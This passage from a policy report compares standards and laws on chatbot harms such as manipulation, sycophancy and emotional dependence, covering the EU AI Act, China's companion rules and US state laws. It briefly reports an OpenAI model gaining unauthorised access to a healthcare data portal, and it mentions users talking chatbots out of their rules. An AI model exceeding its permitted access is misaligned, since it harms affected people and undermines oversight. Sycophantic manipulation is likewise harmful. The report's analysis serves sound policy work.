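The maker can then turn a vague worry that drivers will trust the car too much into a requirement with numbers. For example, the car might have to detect within a few seconds that the driver has looked away, warn him, and slow down safely if he does not respond. Testers can put drivers in a simulator, wait for their attention to wander, and time the car's response. The numbers come from the maker's own safety analysis, so an assessor also has to judge whether they are strict enough.

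The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. Engineers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe, and they drive, simulate and monitor to find the unknown ones. By the same calculation as for test conversations, a maker would need about 3 million representative kilometres without a hazardous event to be 95% confident that such events happen less than once per million kilometres.

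Chatbot developers could adopt the search for unknown scenarios fairly easily. Few testers before 2025 would have thought of a user like Allan Brooks, but once his transcripts were available, developers could add a similar user to their tests. A standard could require developers to search their records for new patterns of harm and to show how they changed their tests after finding each one.

The comparison fails because representative use is harder to define for a chatbot. A car maker can limit a function to motorways in good weather and prevent drivers from turning it on elsewhere. Almost anyone can talk to a general chatbot about almost any subject, so 3 million conversations about recipes would provide little evidence about conversations involving suicide. The outcomes are also harder to judge. A collision is clearly bad and easy to identify, but a change of mind or a warm attachment may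 be good, bad or both.

Drivers and car makers both want to avoid a crash, but someone manipulating a chatbot wants it to fail, and a company that sells companionship may earn more from its most attached users. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which engineers call feature abuse. A chatbot committee should be careful about copying that exclusion, because it would support the kind of misuse defence that OpenAI has raised in the Raine case.

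### The standards compared

The table treats a requirement as testable if an outsider with reasonable access to the product or the company's records could check it.

| Document | Interaction risks covered | Process or outcome | Testable by an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Effects on people, including from foreseeable misuse | Process | Yes, by auditing the company |
| ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005 | The same, in more detail | Guidance on process | No requirements to test |
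| NIST AI 600-1 | Over-reliance and emotional entanglement; jailbreaking under other risks | Suggested process | Partly, from company records |
| IEEE 7014.1 | Mainly harm to users, such as deception, manipulation and dependency | Recommended process and design | Notices, yes; detection of dependency, only with company data |
| prEN 18228 (draft) | Harm from intended use and from foreseeable misuse | Process, with limits set by the company | Yes, against the company's own limits |
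| ETSI EN 304 223 | Attacks, including by users | Process and technical controls | Mostly |
| IEC 62366-1 | Honest errors in using medical devices | Process, including evaluation of the finished interface | Yes, from test records or a repeat test |
| ISO 21448 | Foreseeable misuse of driving functions | Process, with outcome targets set by the maker | Yes, against the maker's targets |

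## What laws and codes of practice require

Lawmakers can bind companies in ways that standards bodies cannot, and several have addressed interaction risks directly. The European Union bans the worst forms of manipulation, leaves the details of its high-risk rules to mostly unfinished standards, and covers the most advanced models through a voluntary code. China, California and New York set out duties for companion chatbots in the rules themselves, including the number of hours between reminders. None of them limits how dependent users may become.

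### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if they meet the same threshold of harm.

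A company can break these rules without meaning to. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that a model may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback that rewards them. The rules could therefore cover sycophancy that a model learned from users' approval, if the harm was serious enough. The guidelines also draw on EU consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a customer's decision. That principle would be relevant to a chatbot that reports only true facts, like the one in Chandra and colleagues' model.

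Two of the Commission's examples show how similar a banned companion chatbot and a lawful one can be. One app uses humanlike features and emotional cues that make people dependent on it and could lead to suicidal behaviour, which the Commission treats as the kind of psychological harm the ban is meant to prevent. The other also uses humanlike design to keep people engaged, but it is lawful because it is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. A tester who read only the replies might find no difference between the apps, so a regulator would need evidence of what happened to the users, which is the hardest kind to get.

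The ban does little to protect someone who misunderstands a chatbot. Under the guidelines, a system that gets facts wrong by accident may not count as deceptive, particularly if the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health. The man with kidney disease would have an even weaker case, because the answer he received was right for most people. Loneliness is also not one of the protected vulnerabilities, because anyone may experience it. However, a company that exploited it could still break the rule on manipulative techniques.

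National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine for a company is generally €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, partly because the fines are high. It also encourages companies to follow industry standards as one way to prevent unintended harm, which could give a document such as IEEE 7014.1 some influence in Europe.

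In *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC recommends that the Act itself recognise the psychological damage of dependency and emotional manipulation, without requiring physical harm. The Commission's guidelines already list psychological harm separately from physical harm, but they are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in them that psychological harm is harder to measure.

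A newer ban deals with harm to people outside the conversation. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives nudification apps as an example. Parliament approved the ban in June 2026 as one of a set of amendments, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and it has applied since 2 December. The ban addresses the sort of images that Grok produced, and it regulates the AI system regardless of what the user typed.

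### Foreseeable misuse and the postponed high-risk rules

The AI Act also requires companies to consider how people might misuse their products, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse much as ISO and IEC do, but adds misuse that results from interaction with other systems, including other AI.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires a company to identify the foreseeable risks of using the system as intended and to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse. The company must reduce these risks to an acceptable level and consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds defined beforehand, but the draft European standard on risk management would let the company choose the thresholds itself.

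*Recital 65* in the Act's preamble weakens this duty in cases where users talk a chatbot out of its rules. It states that providers should not have to give a system specific additional training to address foreseeable misuse, though it encourages them to consider doing so where necessary. Refusal training is one of the main defences against a persuasive user. A company could cite the recital to argue that filters and warnings were enough, although a recital only helps to interpret the law and does not override it.

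Most companion chatbots fall outside the Act's high-risk category, which covers uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and assessing credit. The category also covers emotion recognition, which the Act defines by the use of biometric data. A companion that inferred sadness from a user's voice might therefore qualify, but one that inferred it from text would not.

The EU has postponed these duties because the standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one of August 2025. The start of the high-risk rules has been moved back by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for AI in regulated products.

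| EU rule | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 |
| Same duties for models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
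| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers who leave the detail to standards can draw on technical expertise they lack, but they give up control of the timetable. The bans on manipulation don't depend on a standard, so they did not have to wait for one, but companies have only general wording and a set of examples to work from.

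Other EU laws fill part of the gap. The Commission's guidelines describe the General Product Safety Regulation as a safety net for consumer products, including those with AI that is not high-risk. These products must be safe for mental as well as physical health under normal and reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. The regulation clearly covers an AI doll, but it is less certain whether it covers a stand-alone app. Consumer law also prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices, whether or not they cause significant harm, so it could cover an AI companion that pressured a lonely user into buying a subscription.

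### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The makers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can meet these duties by following the EU's code or show compliance in another way. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would affect about 5 to 15 companies.

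The full text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires every signatory to the chapter to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The methods include persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. The definition mentions multi-turn conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect, so a company that tested only single messages would have trouble showing that it had covered the risk.

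A signatory must describe scenarios in which the harm could occur, evaluate the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable before releasing it. After release, it must monitor the model, for example through user feedback. Under the code, evaluations should have external validity, meaning their results should be a reasonable guide to what happens outside the test. A company can support this by documenting how the test differs from real use. In the Oxford-led medical trial, simulated patients did far better than people, which suggests that such documentation would be especially important for tests with simulated users.

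A chatbot that a foreign government used to mislead voters would easily fit the definition. The definition would exclude Sewell Seltzer's attachment to a chatbot character, because nobody was targeting a population, and it would also exclude Allan Brooks's delusion and the painkiller case. A sycophantic chatbot with hundreds of millions of users arguably distorts the beliefs of a large population, but it would be hard to call this distortion strategic.

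Signatories also have to look for risks beyond the four, and the code lists public mental health among the examples they should draw on. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Emotional dependence often doesn't meet this condition, because people have become attached to much weaker chatbots. A signatory could consider its users' mental health, conclude that the risk is not systemic and take it no further under the code. The safety chapter applies only to companies that provide models, so a company that builds a companion app on someone else's model has no duties under it.

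In 2026 a taskforce of signatories began working out what the commitment on manipulation means in practice. At its third meeting, in March, it discussed how to write realistic scenarios in which people encounter manipulation through chatbots, other applications or widely distributed AI-generated content. The civil society project CADE reports in *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* that these scenarios are meant to guide testing and the methods need further work. The results will depend largely on which scenarios are chosen, as NIST's pilot showed with its eight prompts about a barbecue.

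At the fourth meeting, on 17 July, the Commission's AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could supplement the tests done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The taskforce also examined clauses that let a company reconsider its safety approach if competitors release potentially unsafe models. The AI Office stressed that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. For example, if a rival's chatbot became more persuasive by making more false claims, a signatory might be tempted to use such a clause to tolerate the same behaviour in its own chatbot.

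The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It presents the code of practice as comparable to a standard, but European Parliament Research points out that only a harmonised standard gives companies a presumption of conformity.

### China's rules for human-like interaction services

China has gone furthest in directly regulating emotional dependence on AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They apply to AI services offered to the public in China that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction.

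According to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the rules exclude customer service, answering factual questions, work assistance, education and scientific research as long as they involve no ongoing emotional interaction. That condition matters because many of the British teenagers in McStay's survey used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, as a companion. A company that advertises only homework help will presumably claim the exclusion, but it is unclear how many users have to confide in its chatbot before it becomes a human-like interaction service.

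The measures address dependence partly through the product's design. Providers must not set out to replace users' real social contact, control them psychologically or make them addicted. They also must not cater to users excessively, encourage emotional dependence in a way that damages real relationships, or use emotional manipulation to push them into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. The ban on excessive catering amounts to a rule against sycophancy, which few laws contain. But assessors would have no test for what counts as excessive, so they could easily disagree.

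Providers have to respond to distress in stages. If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must produce calming replies and encourage the person to seek help. If the provider detects a threat to life, such as suicidal intent, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or the emergency contact the user gave at sign-up. The duty also covers major financial loss, so it could apply to someone about to send their savings to a fraudster.

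When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display pop-ups reminding the user that the content comes from AI. It must also remind users how long they have spent after every two hours of continuous use. These duties are easy to check, but they rely on warnings, which rank last in Guide 51's order of remedies.

Children get stronger protection. Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to anyone under 18, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must take steps to identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits. Parents can receive safety alerts, see a summary of their child's use and block particular characters.

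None of the duties that Latham & Watkins lists depends on a technical standard. Instead, providers carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial cyberspace authority, which reviews it in writing once a year. The assessment includes users' ages, how long they use the service, and how the provider recognises extreme situations and handles complaints. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment before they list it. This check gives the rules much of their practical force, because an app that isn't in the stores reaches few users.

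The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, serious violations carry fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if they harm someone's life or health. Authorities can also suspend new registrations or the whole service, which would worry a large company far more.

### Companion laws in California and New York

California and New York have passed narrower laws. New York's, in force since November 2025, defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about the user's feelings and keeps up a conversation about personal matters. The operator must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring people to crisis services. It must also tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, though it need not do this more than once a day. If the interaction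 continues, it must repeat the notice at least every three hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. An operator must identify the chatbot as AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The operator must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details on its website.

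When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In China and New York, by contrast, public authorities enforce the companion rules.

From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must describe their protocols, state how many times they referred users to crisis services, and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. An earlier draft of the law would also have required them to report how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. That figure would have been more revealing than the number of referrals because it concerns the chatbot's own behavior.

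Federal proposals go further than either state's law. The GUARD Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and make companies verify every user's age. As introduced, it would also require chatbots to disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human. A December 2025 executive order sought to restrict state AI laws, but it exempted child safety from the federal legislation it directed officials to draft. Laws like California's therefore have some protection from that plan, though less where they concern adults than where they concern minors.

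The Federal Trade Commission can investigate companies without a new law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' harmful effects on children and teenagers. The order did not set a standard for those tests, but it required an explanation that most of the laws do not require.

### One companion chatbot under four sets of rules

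Suppose a company launches Mira, a text-based companion chatbot that remembers past conversations and offers romantic characters. Mira runs on another company's model and soon has 2 million registered users in each place the table covers, some of them teenagers. The table compares the main rules written for AI.

| | European Union | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | No set test, since Mira is not high-risk | Safety assessment before launch and when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | No set test, but a protocol on suicide and self-harm | No set test, but a similar protocol |
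| Disclose | That users are dealing with AI | The same, with reminders about dependence and time spent | That Mira is AI if users could be misled; break reminders for known minors; the protocol | That Mira is not human, at the start and every three hours |
| Report | Nothing routine under the AI Act | The assessment, to the provincial authority | Crisis referrals and protocols, yearly from July 2027 | Nothing routine |

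Only China requires an assessment before launch, and the listed contents do not include a trial of how Mira affects people. The company could file a complete report without knowing whether its users became lonelier. The EU would not require a report, but the company would still have a strong reason to study its users. The EU's ban on manipulation depends on whether the company could reasonably have foreseen significant harm and on what it did to prevent it.

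The reminders a user sees would depend on where he lives. Someone who talked to Mira for two hours and 50 minutes every night for 30 days would spend 85 hours with it. In New York he would see a notice at the start of each night's conversation. In China he could also see a reminder every night after two hours. In California an adult might never see one, because the break reminders are for known minors and he would always stop before the third hour. The EU requires that people be informed that they are dealing with AI, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains, but it sets no timetable for repeating the notice.

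Suppose a 15-year-old tells Mira she is 30 so she can talk to a romantic character. Her lie is foreseeable misuse. China expects the company to take measures to identify minors, so it couldn't rely on her stated age alone. Most of California's extra protections apply only if the company knows that the user is a minor, which gives a company that doesn't check users' ages an advantage over one that does.

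California's reports could also be hard to interpret. If Mira made 10,000 crisis referrals one year and 20,000 the next, the increase might be because its users were in greater distress, it had more users, or it had become better at recognising distress. The law requires the reports to include the number of referrals but not the number of users, so a reader could not calculate the rate of referrals per user.

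China's requirement to contact someone close to a user in danger is the most intrusive. If Mira wrongly identified one user in 2,000 as being in danger, the company would contact the relatives or friends of 1,000 people who did not need it. California and New York instead require the company to refer the user to crisis services, and the AI Act requires neither step. A referral does not reveal a private conversation to the user's family, but it is less likely to save someone who ignores it.

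Penalties vary just as much. A 30-day breach could cost $450,000 in New York, 15 times China's highest fine under the measures. In California, 5,000 teenagers who each showed that one violation had injured them could claim at least $5 million in total. The EU's maximum penalty is much higher, but a regulator would have to prove manipulation and significant harm to impose it, whereas a missing notice in New York is easy to prove.

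### Evidence on whether the rules work

There is little direct evidence so far that any of these rules reduce harm. China's measures have been in force for less than five months, California's first reports are not due until July 2027, and most of the EU's high-risk duties have yet to apply. The EU's manipulation ban is older, but it can deter companies without leaving a public record, so a lack of cases would not show whether it had worked.

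The findings of Cheng, McStay, Zhao and their colleagues give reason to doubt that AI labels and time thresholds help much. But none of their studies tested the reminders themselves, which might still get some people to go to bed.

The duty to respond to distress has somewhat better support, because OpenAI's retraining shows that a developer can improve a chatbot's replies to people at risk. No one yet knows whether those people then fare better. A rise in referrals would not be enough to establish this, as OpenAI's own account of the Raine case shows.

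Comparing harm before and after a law took effect would be unreliable too, because companies change their models every few months. Comparing New York with a state that has no such law would avoid some of this problem, but only if companies offered different versions of their models in different states.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. A company could randomly assign users to pop-up reminders every one, two or three hours, then compare how often they had very long sessions and, with their consent, how they felt some weeks later. If 5% of users normally had such sessions, about 6,700 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4%. Mira could recruit enough people from less than 2% of its users in one country. Measuring the effect on suicide would require far more people, but a regulator could at least find out whether the reminders change behaviour before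 making every company use them.

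## Expert surveys and the positions in the policy debate

Evidence on which rules reduce harm is so scarce that rule-makers have to rely partly on expert judgement. Two studies published in 2026 report how experts rank interaction risks and how often large companies acknowledge them. Neither study covers whether formal standards should include such risks, and the debate over that question involves disagreements about values and institutions as well as facts.

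### How experts rank interaction risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks for the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

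The category closest to interaction risk is "overreliance and unsafe use", which covers people who trust a system too much, treat it as human or become emotionally dependent on it. It came 20th out of 24 for expected severity, but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that worried them most.

Part of the gap may exist because different people answered the two questions. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, while everyone could choose from all 24 risks when naming their top concerns. The severity scale also matters, because its top level began at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. It listed ten kinds of harm, including property damage and loss of privacy, but had no heading for dependence, loneliness or mental illness, so an expert who expected chatbots to make ten million people a little lonelier had no obvious place to record it.

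The study has no separate ranking for manipulation, which is split across four categories. A model's ability to persuade and manipulate people falls under "dangerous capabilities", which shared the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5. Scams that use AI fall under fraud, and propaganda campaigns fall under disinformation, which 22.1% of the experts placed among their top three concerns. A chatbot that misleads people by accident falls under false information, which scored 3.44. The study therefore does not show that experts rank manipulation first, since dangerous capabilities also include designing weapons and hacking, and many experts probably had those in mind.

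The experts considered users among the most vulnerable groups but at most moderately responsible for dealing with the risks. They gave far more responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to "governance actors". The survey combined governments, regulators and standards bodies in that group, so its results can't show whether the experts would prefer a law or a standard. One expert on over-reliance put the responsibility on companies that buy or license a model, since they can ignore methods that would reduce the problem. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice does not cover those companies.

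A survey like this can help a committee decide which hazards to examine first, but its rankings deserve more trust than its percentages. The panel gave each of the 24 risks, including over-reliance (misplaced trust in AI), at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage. Specialists who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The researchers did not ask which precautions work, so the survey cannot show that a standard would reduce any of the risks.

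### What large companies publish

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies publicly acknowledge the same 24 risks. They collected 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, mostly in early 2026. A language model classified the relevant passages, and human reviewers checked the results.

Of the 100 largest companies, 41 acknowledged discrimination, 29 acknowledged fraud (the category that includes targeted manipulation), and only six acknowledged over-reliance. An estimated 1.5% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged over-reliance, but that estimate is based on those six and one company from a random sample of smaller ones, which was weighted to count as nine.

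These figures describe what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some precaution against AI risks, but they rarely linked it to a particular risk. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock exchange, and includes oil companies and food manufacturers that have little reason to discuss people's attachment to chatbots. The figure of six is therefore poor evidence that chatbot makers ignore dependence.

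This evidence is stronger for companies that deploy AI, as 96 of the 100 companies do. The Delphi experts rated these companies' responsibility to address over-reliance at an average of 4.1 out of 5, yet only about 6% of them acknowledged it. Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a few common risks, plus any others relevant to their industry and role in AI. Under such a scheme, a companion chatbot maker could have to report on dependence, while an oil company would not.

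### The case for formal standards

In December 2025 ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, issued the Seoul Statement on AI standards. The text, in ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), commits them to "actively incorporate socio-technical dimensions in standards development". It describes AI's effects as depending partly on "how it interacts with people, organizations, the environment, and society at large". A committee that wanted to write a standard on dependence could cite the statement in support, but it does not mention chatbots, manipulation or dependence, and it sets no deadline. Andrew McStay and the IEEE working group behind IEEE 7014.1 have gone further by writing a document that addresses dependence.

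Fraser argued in 2024, after Sewell Setzer's death, that the risks from chatbots "are not just technical risks with technical solutions", and that mandatory guardrails should therefore require humane design of "interfaces, interactions and relationships" as well as responsible procedures. Fraser also wanted regulators to have an "off switch", the power to remove a harmful system from the market.

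Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, divide the possible rules into three kinds. "Locks and blocks", such as age checks and content filters, limit what users can reach. Relational measures address unhealthy patterns between a user and a chatbot, and accountability measures make the company show what it has done. Fraser and colleagues consider Australia's online safety code strong on accountability and on locks and blocks, but think it could do more on relational measures. They consider OpenAI's own policies world-leading on relational measures but light on accountability, and they want regulators to combine all three kinds.

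Fraser supports much of what a formal standard might contain, but wants the obligation to come from law, and mainly proposes a general legal duty of care. Fraser argues that a company gains power over people by controlling a relationship they value, and that rules aimed at a list of specific harms do not limit this power.

Competition is the best reason for companies to share a standard. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to prefer a chatbot that flatters them, so a company that made its chatbot less flattering might lose users to a rival that did not, even if both companies would prefer to change. A common requirement removes that disadvantage if enough companies follow it, but enough companies will probably follow a voluntary standard only if customers, insurers or regulators insist on it.

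### The case for covering only severe manipulation

The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice took a narrower view, limiting the code's manipulation risk to strategic distortion aimed at large populations or powerful people. Google DeepMind made a similar choice in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Its threshold covers models that could systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company's manipulation experiments are a way to test for this ability.

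Supporters of a narrow scope can argue that strict rules work only for a short list of harms. If a test result can delay a release, the company and its assessors have to agree on what counts as a failure, and they are more likely to agree about severe harm to many people than about too much influence on one person. A narrow scope also excludes ordinary persuasion. Advertisements, sermons and a friend's advice to leave a bad job all change what people do, and few people want a safety standard to cover them.

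The disadvantage is that the rule misses serious harm to one person at a time. Allan Brooks's delusion falls far below Google's threshold, and so would the case of the man with kidney disease, even if the painkillers had killed him. A standard limited to severe manipulation makes sense only if other rules cover people like them.

### The case for other laws, parents and company policy

OpenAI removed persuasion from its equivalent framework five months before Google added manipulation to its own. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In 2024, the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. The April 2025 version focuses on harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet its criteria.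 It planned to address persuasion by applying its rules on political use and investigating people who misuse its products.

Both frameworks deal with severe harm, so the two companies seem to disagree mainly on the factual question of whether a persuasive model could plausibly cause harm on that scale. A risk covered by such a framework can hold up a release. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, but it did not make it a category in the Preparedness Framework. Either company can change its policy again without anyone else's agreement.

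*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the US think tank ITIF, argues that parents should make most decisions about their children, because a feature that harms one child may help another and parents are better placed than legislators to judge which. Parents could set a flag on a child's device that tells apps the user is under age, and could adjust time limits, rewards for continued use and how flattering a chatbot is.

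Ambrose opposes mandatory break reminders and bans on sycophancy. Ambrose also opposes a general duty of care, arguing that it is too vague and that companies would block helpful conversations about suicide or sexuality to avoid lawsuits. By August 2026 there were nearly 100 state bills on chatbots in the United States, and Ambrose warns that companies could face rules that differ from state to state.

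Ambrose's report still supports some rules, including crisis referrals for suicidal children and a Utah bill that would require a mental health chatbot to pose no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. It also urges the industry to write shared safety standards, including disclosures about emotional dependency and procedures for responding to self-harm. These proposals are surprisingly close to parts of IEEE 7014.1, but the call for disclosures fits awkwardly with the report's view that warning labels and disclosures mostly don't work.

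The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* proposes that Congress require accounts that let parents monitor and control their children's use of AI. But Ambrose warns that requiring companies to keep logs of children's conversations could endanger those whose parents do not have their best interests at heart. Parental controls also would not have helped Brooks, who was an adult. To protect adults, supporters of this position have to rely on consumer law, lawsuits and company policy.

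The advantage of company policy is speed. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within three days of releasing it, while a standards committee can take years to agree on a text. Courts are also slower than companies and can act only after someone has been harmed, but they can deal with harms that nobody predicted.

Critics of self-regulation want outside checks. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), Robbie Torney of the advocacy group Common Sense Media argued that we cannot rely on platforms alone "to grade their own homework" when profit conflicts with child safety. A commentary from Georgetown Law (2025) criticizes OpenAI for choosing its own metrics and publishing single snapshots, which do not let the public judge whether harms are declining. A reporting standard could address that criticism without limiting what the chatbot does.

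### Legitimacy and measurement

A committee of engineers can work out how quickly a machine should stop, but it has no special authority to decide how much a chatbot may influence a voter or a lonely person. Large companies can also afford to send staff to years of meetings, while most patients' groups cannot. In ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025), ITU's Seizo Onoe calls standards "technical tools to uphold the principles we want to live by", which leaves open whose principles they are. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* notes that AI standards often deal with only a few human rights, or replace them with words such as "ethics", "safety" or "trust".

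Committees could avoid much of this difficulty by standardising the measurement and leaving the limit to elected lawmakers. For example, a standard could specify how to estimate the share of users who show signs of dependence, and a parliament could decide what share is too high. The Seoul Statement also promises attention to human rights and wider participation, although that promise alone does not cover participants' travel costs. The objection is strong against a committee that sets its own limit on persuasion but weak against a requirement to report test results, especially since the alternative is often a product manager deciding in private.

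Poor measurement is a more practical difficulty. The trials described earlier rarely establish when influence becomes harmful, and automated judges often disagree with each other. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds little scientific evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, though it describes growing evidence that the two are correlated. A standard that banned humanlike voices, for example, could remove a feature people enjoy without protecting anyone.

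A committee can still require companies to assess the risk and publish what they find, and reporting alone sometimes changes behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of listed companies in the UK, which cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once they had to report them. But dependence on chatbots, unlike emissions, has no standard unit, so companies would first need a shared definition. Without one, each could report whichever figure made its product look best.

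### Responsibility and paternalism

Some people hold users responsible, at least when users have broken the rules, and OpenAI argues this in its defence in the Raine case. One expert in the Delphi study likewise considered users primarily responsible for protecting their own autonomy when they delegate decisions to AI.

This does not settle the matter, partly because the study's definition of responsibility combines who ought to act, who is able to act and whose conduct contributes to the harm. The user who invents a story about a locksmith does most to cause the theft of the car, but the developer may be better able to prevent the chatbot from helping. The neighbour whose car is stolen had no say in what either of them did. Blaming one does not excuse the other, just as a burglar is guilty even if the law requires landlords to fit decent locks. A standard should still require only reasonable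 precautions, since no developer can stop every determined user.

Rules that protect users from their own choices are harder to justify, particularly for adults. Fraser and colleagues, who favour strong regulation, accept that attachment to a chatbot is not inherently unhealthy and that companion chatbots often supplement human relationships instead of replacing them. Ambrose adds that young people ask chatbots private questions they would not ask at home, and that users prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad. If so, a rule against flattery would take away something people want. Ambrose also cites Anthropic research that found only 9% of its chatbot's answers to be sycophantic, but at that rate someone who asked ten questions a day would get about one sycophantic answer daily.

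People may also enjoy a reply and later regret following it, as some Claude users did after sending messages it had drafted. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues separately that children learn what behaviour is acceptable partly from other children's negative reactions, which a friend who always approves doesn't provide.

Ambrose would let parents reduce a chatbot's flattery. A standard could give adults the same choice by requiring companies to offer a less agreeable setting or make it the default. Such a rule would restrict the company's design much more than the user's freedom. It would also do little for someone like Brooks, who might well have switched back to the more agreeable version.

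### Scope and false assurance

Committees, auditors and safety teams have limited time, and some people would rather they spent it on possible catastrophes. Over-reliance ranked low in severity in the Delphi study, which gives this view some support. Australia's latest plans also put the most advanced systems first. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that in November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised a law with safety and security standards for frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly.

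The immediate concern was hacking. An OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Australia's public healthcare system in June, and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) describes unease about a string of such incidents. Fraser responded in an article the next day, asking whether the country was focused on the right risks and warning that Australians might remain unprotected from harms that are already widespread. In March, Bello y Villarino and Fraser had questioned whether the government's earlier plan would be enough in *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point* (2026).

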